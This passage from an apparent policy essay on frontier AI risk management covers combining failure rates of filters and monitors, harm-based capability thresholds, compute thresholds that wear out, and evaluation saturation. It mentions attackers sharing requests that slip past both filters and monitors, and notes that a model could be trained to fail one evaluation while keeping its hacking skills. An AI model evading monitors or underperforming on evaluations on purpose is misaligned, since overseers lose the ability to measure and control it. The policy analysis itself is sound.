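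AI developers could collect failure rates for their filters, monitoring and customer checks, but combining those rates would be harder. If a filter misses 1 harmful request in 100 and a separate monitor also misses 1 in 100, together they miss 1 in 10,000, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. If the same cleverly worded requests get past both, together they still miss 1 in 100. Attackers look for such requests and share them, a problem that ordinary equipment failures don't pose. Last year's failure rate may therefore be a poor guide to next year's, even if the company measured it perfectly.

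### Using a limit on harm to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues also describe how a company could derive a capability threshold from a limit on harm. The company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. It would set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the acceptable amount without more safeguards.

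In the cyber example, if the limit is $1 billion a year in harm from attacks on large companies' networks, then 5,000 × chance of success × $4 million must stay below $1 billion, which means the chance of success must stay below 5%. A publicly available model that succeeded more often would need more safeguards. Filters that reduced the harm to 55% of what it would otherwise be would raise the threshold to about 9%.

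This approach makes a threshold much easier to argue about. An outsider who thinks 5% is too high can challenge the number of attacks, the damage or the limit itself. The approach also lets a company measure different risks in the same unit, so it doesn't accidentally tolerate far more harm from one than from another. Like the EU's Code, it makes a company state its limit before seeing a model's results.

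One objection is that the estimates are too poor. If the average damage were $400,000 instead of $4 million, the threshold would be 50% instead of 5%. GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts (20%), would exceed the lower threshold but not the higher one. The science hasn't settled since Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on how to manage these risks.

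Koessler and colleagues largely accept the objection. They would use risk estimates to inform a release decision but not as its only basis, and they don't want the estimates to determine capability thresholds either. Anterola and colleagues likewise say their calculation shouldn't determine whether a company releases a model.

This seems right for release decisions, where a tenfold error could let a dangerous model out. It is less persuasive as a reason to avoid the estimates altogether. A company that sets its threshold at 16 attacks out of 20 has accepted some expected harm, whether or not it has calculated how much. A rough calculation at least shows which assumptions matter most, and therefore what to measure next.

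### Training compute and rules that wear out

A regulator could avoid all these estimates by relying on training computation, or "compute", which SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already use to help select the models they cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that no other measure is better for selecting models, partly because outsiders can verify it.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. This loose connection weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 7 × 10^25 next year. It would then fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 without being any less dangerous. Computing power also gets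 cheaper, so more companies can cross the threshold with models that aren't advanced.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects earlier laws that failed in this way because they regulated a stand-in for what mattered. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised the limit six times, reaching 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link many cheap, unrestricted computers into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers. The government kept using the measure until 2006, long after it had stopped preventing anyone from getting powerful computing.

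A proxy can also fail because someone finds a way round it. In 1967 the US and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full circle, so technically they were never in orbit.

Lawmakers can slow this process by stating a rule's purpose in the law, reviewing it regularly and letting a regulator update the number. They can also add a second test. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. Legislators later replaced the performance test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which narrowed the law instead of keeping it up to date.

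Updating thresholds is particularly difficult for US federal agencies. Changing a regulation can take several months to several years. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Congress would therefore be wise to say explicitly that an agency may change a compute threshold, and perhaps that it may switch to a different measure.

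Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* doubts that compute thresholds will stay useful. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them, but only for choosing which models to evaluate, and would base release decisions on the evaluations themselves. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats them as a filter and calls for a built-in way to update them. Mistakes are less serious when a threshold is used only as a filter. A harmless model above it undergoes some unnecessary testing, though a dangerous model below it could still escape attention.

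Evaluations can also become less informative over time. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a well-known set of hacking puzzles, because the best models already solve about 93% of it. Their own network attack could soon have the same problem, since Mythos Preview completed it 6 times out of 10 in the spring. A legal threshold would also give companies a reason to train a model to fail that attack while leaving its other hacking skills intact. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the details of the network secret and replacing it regularly. It would then also have to run older models on each new version to tell whether a change in scores came from the models or the test.
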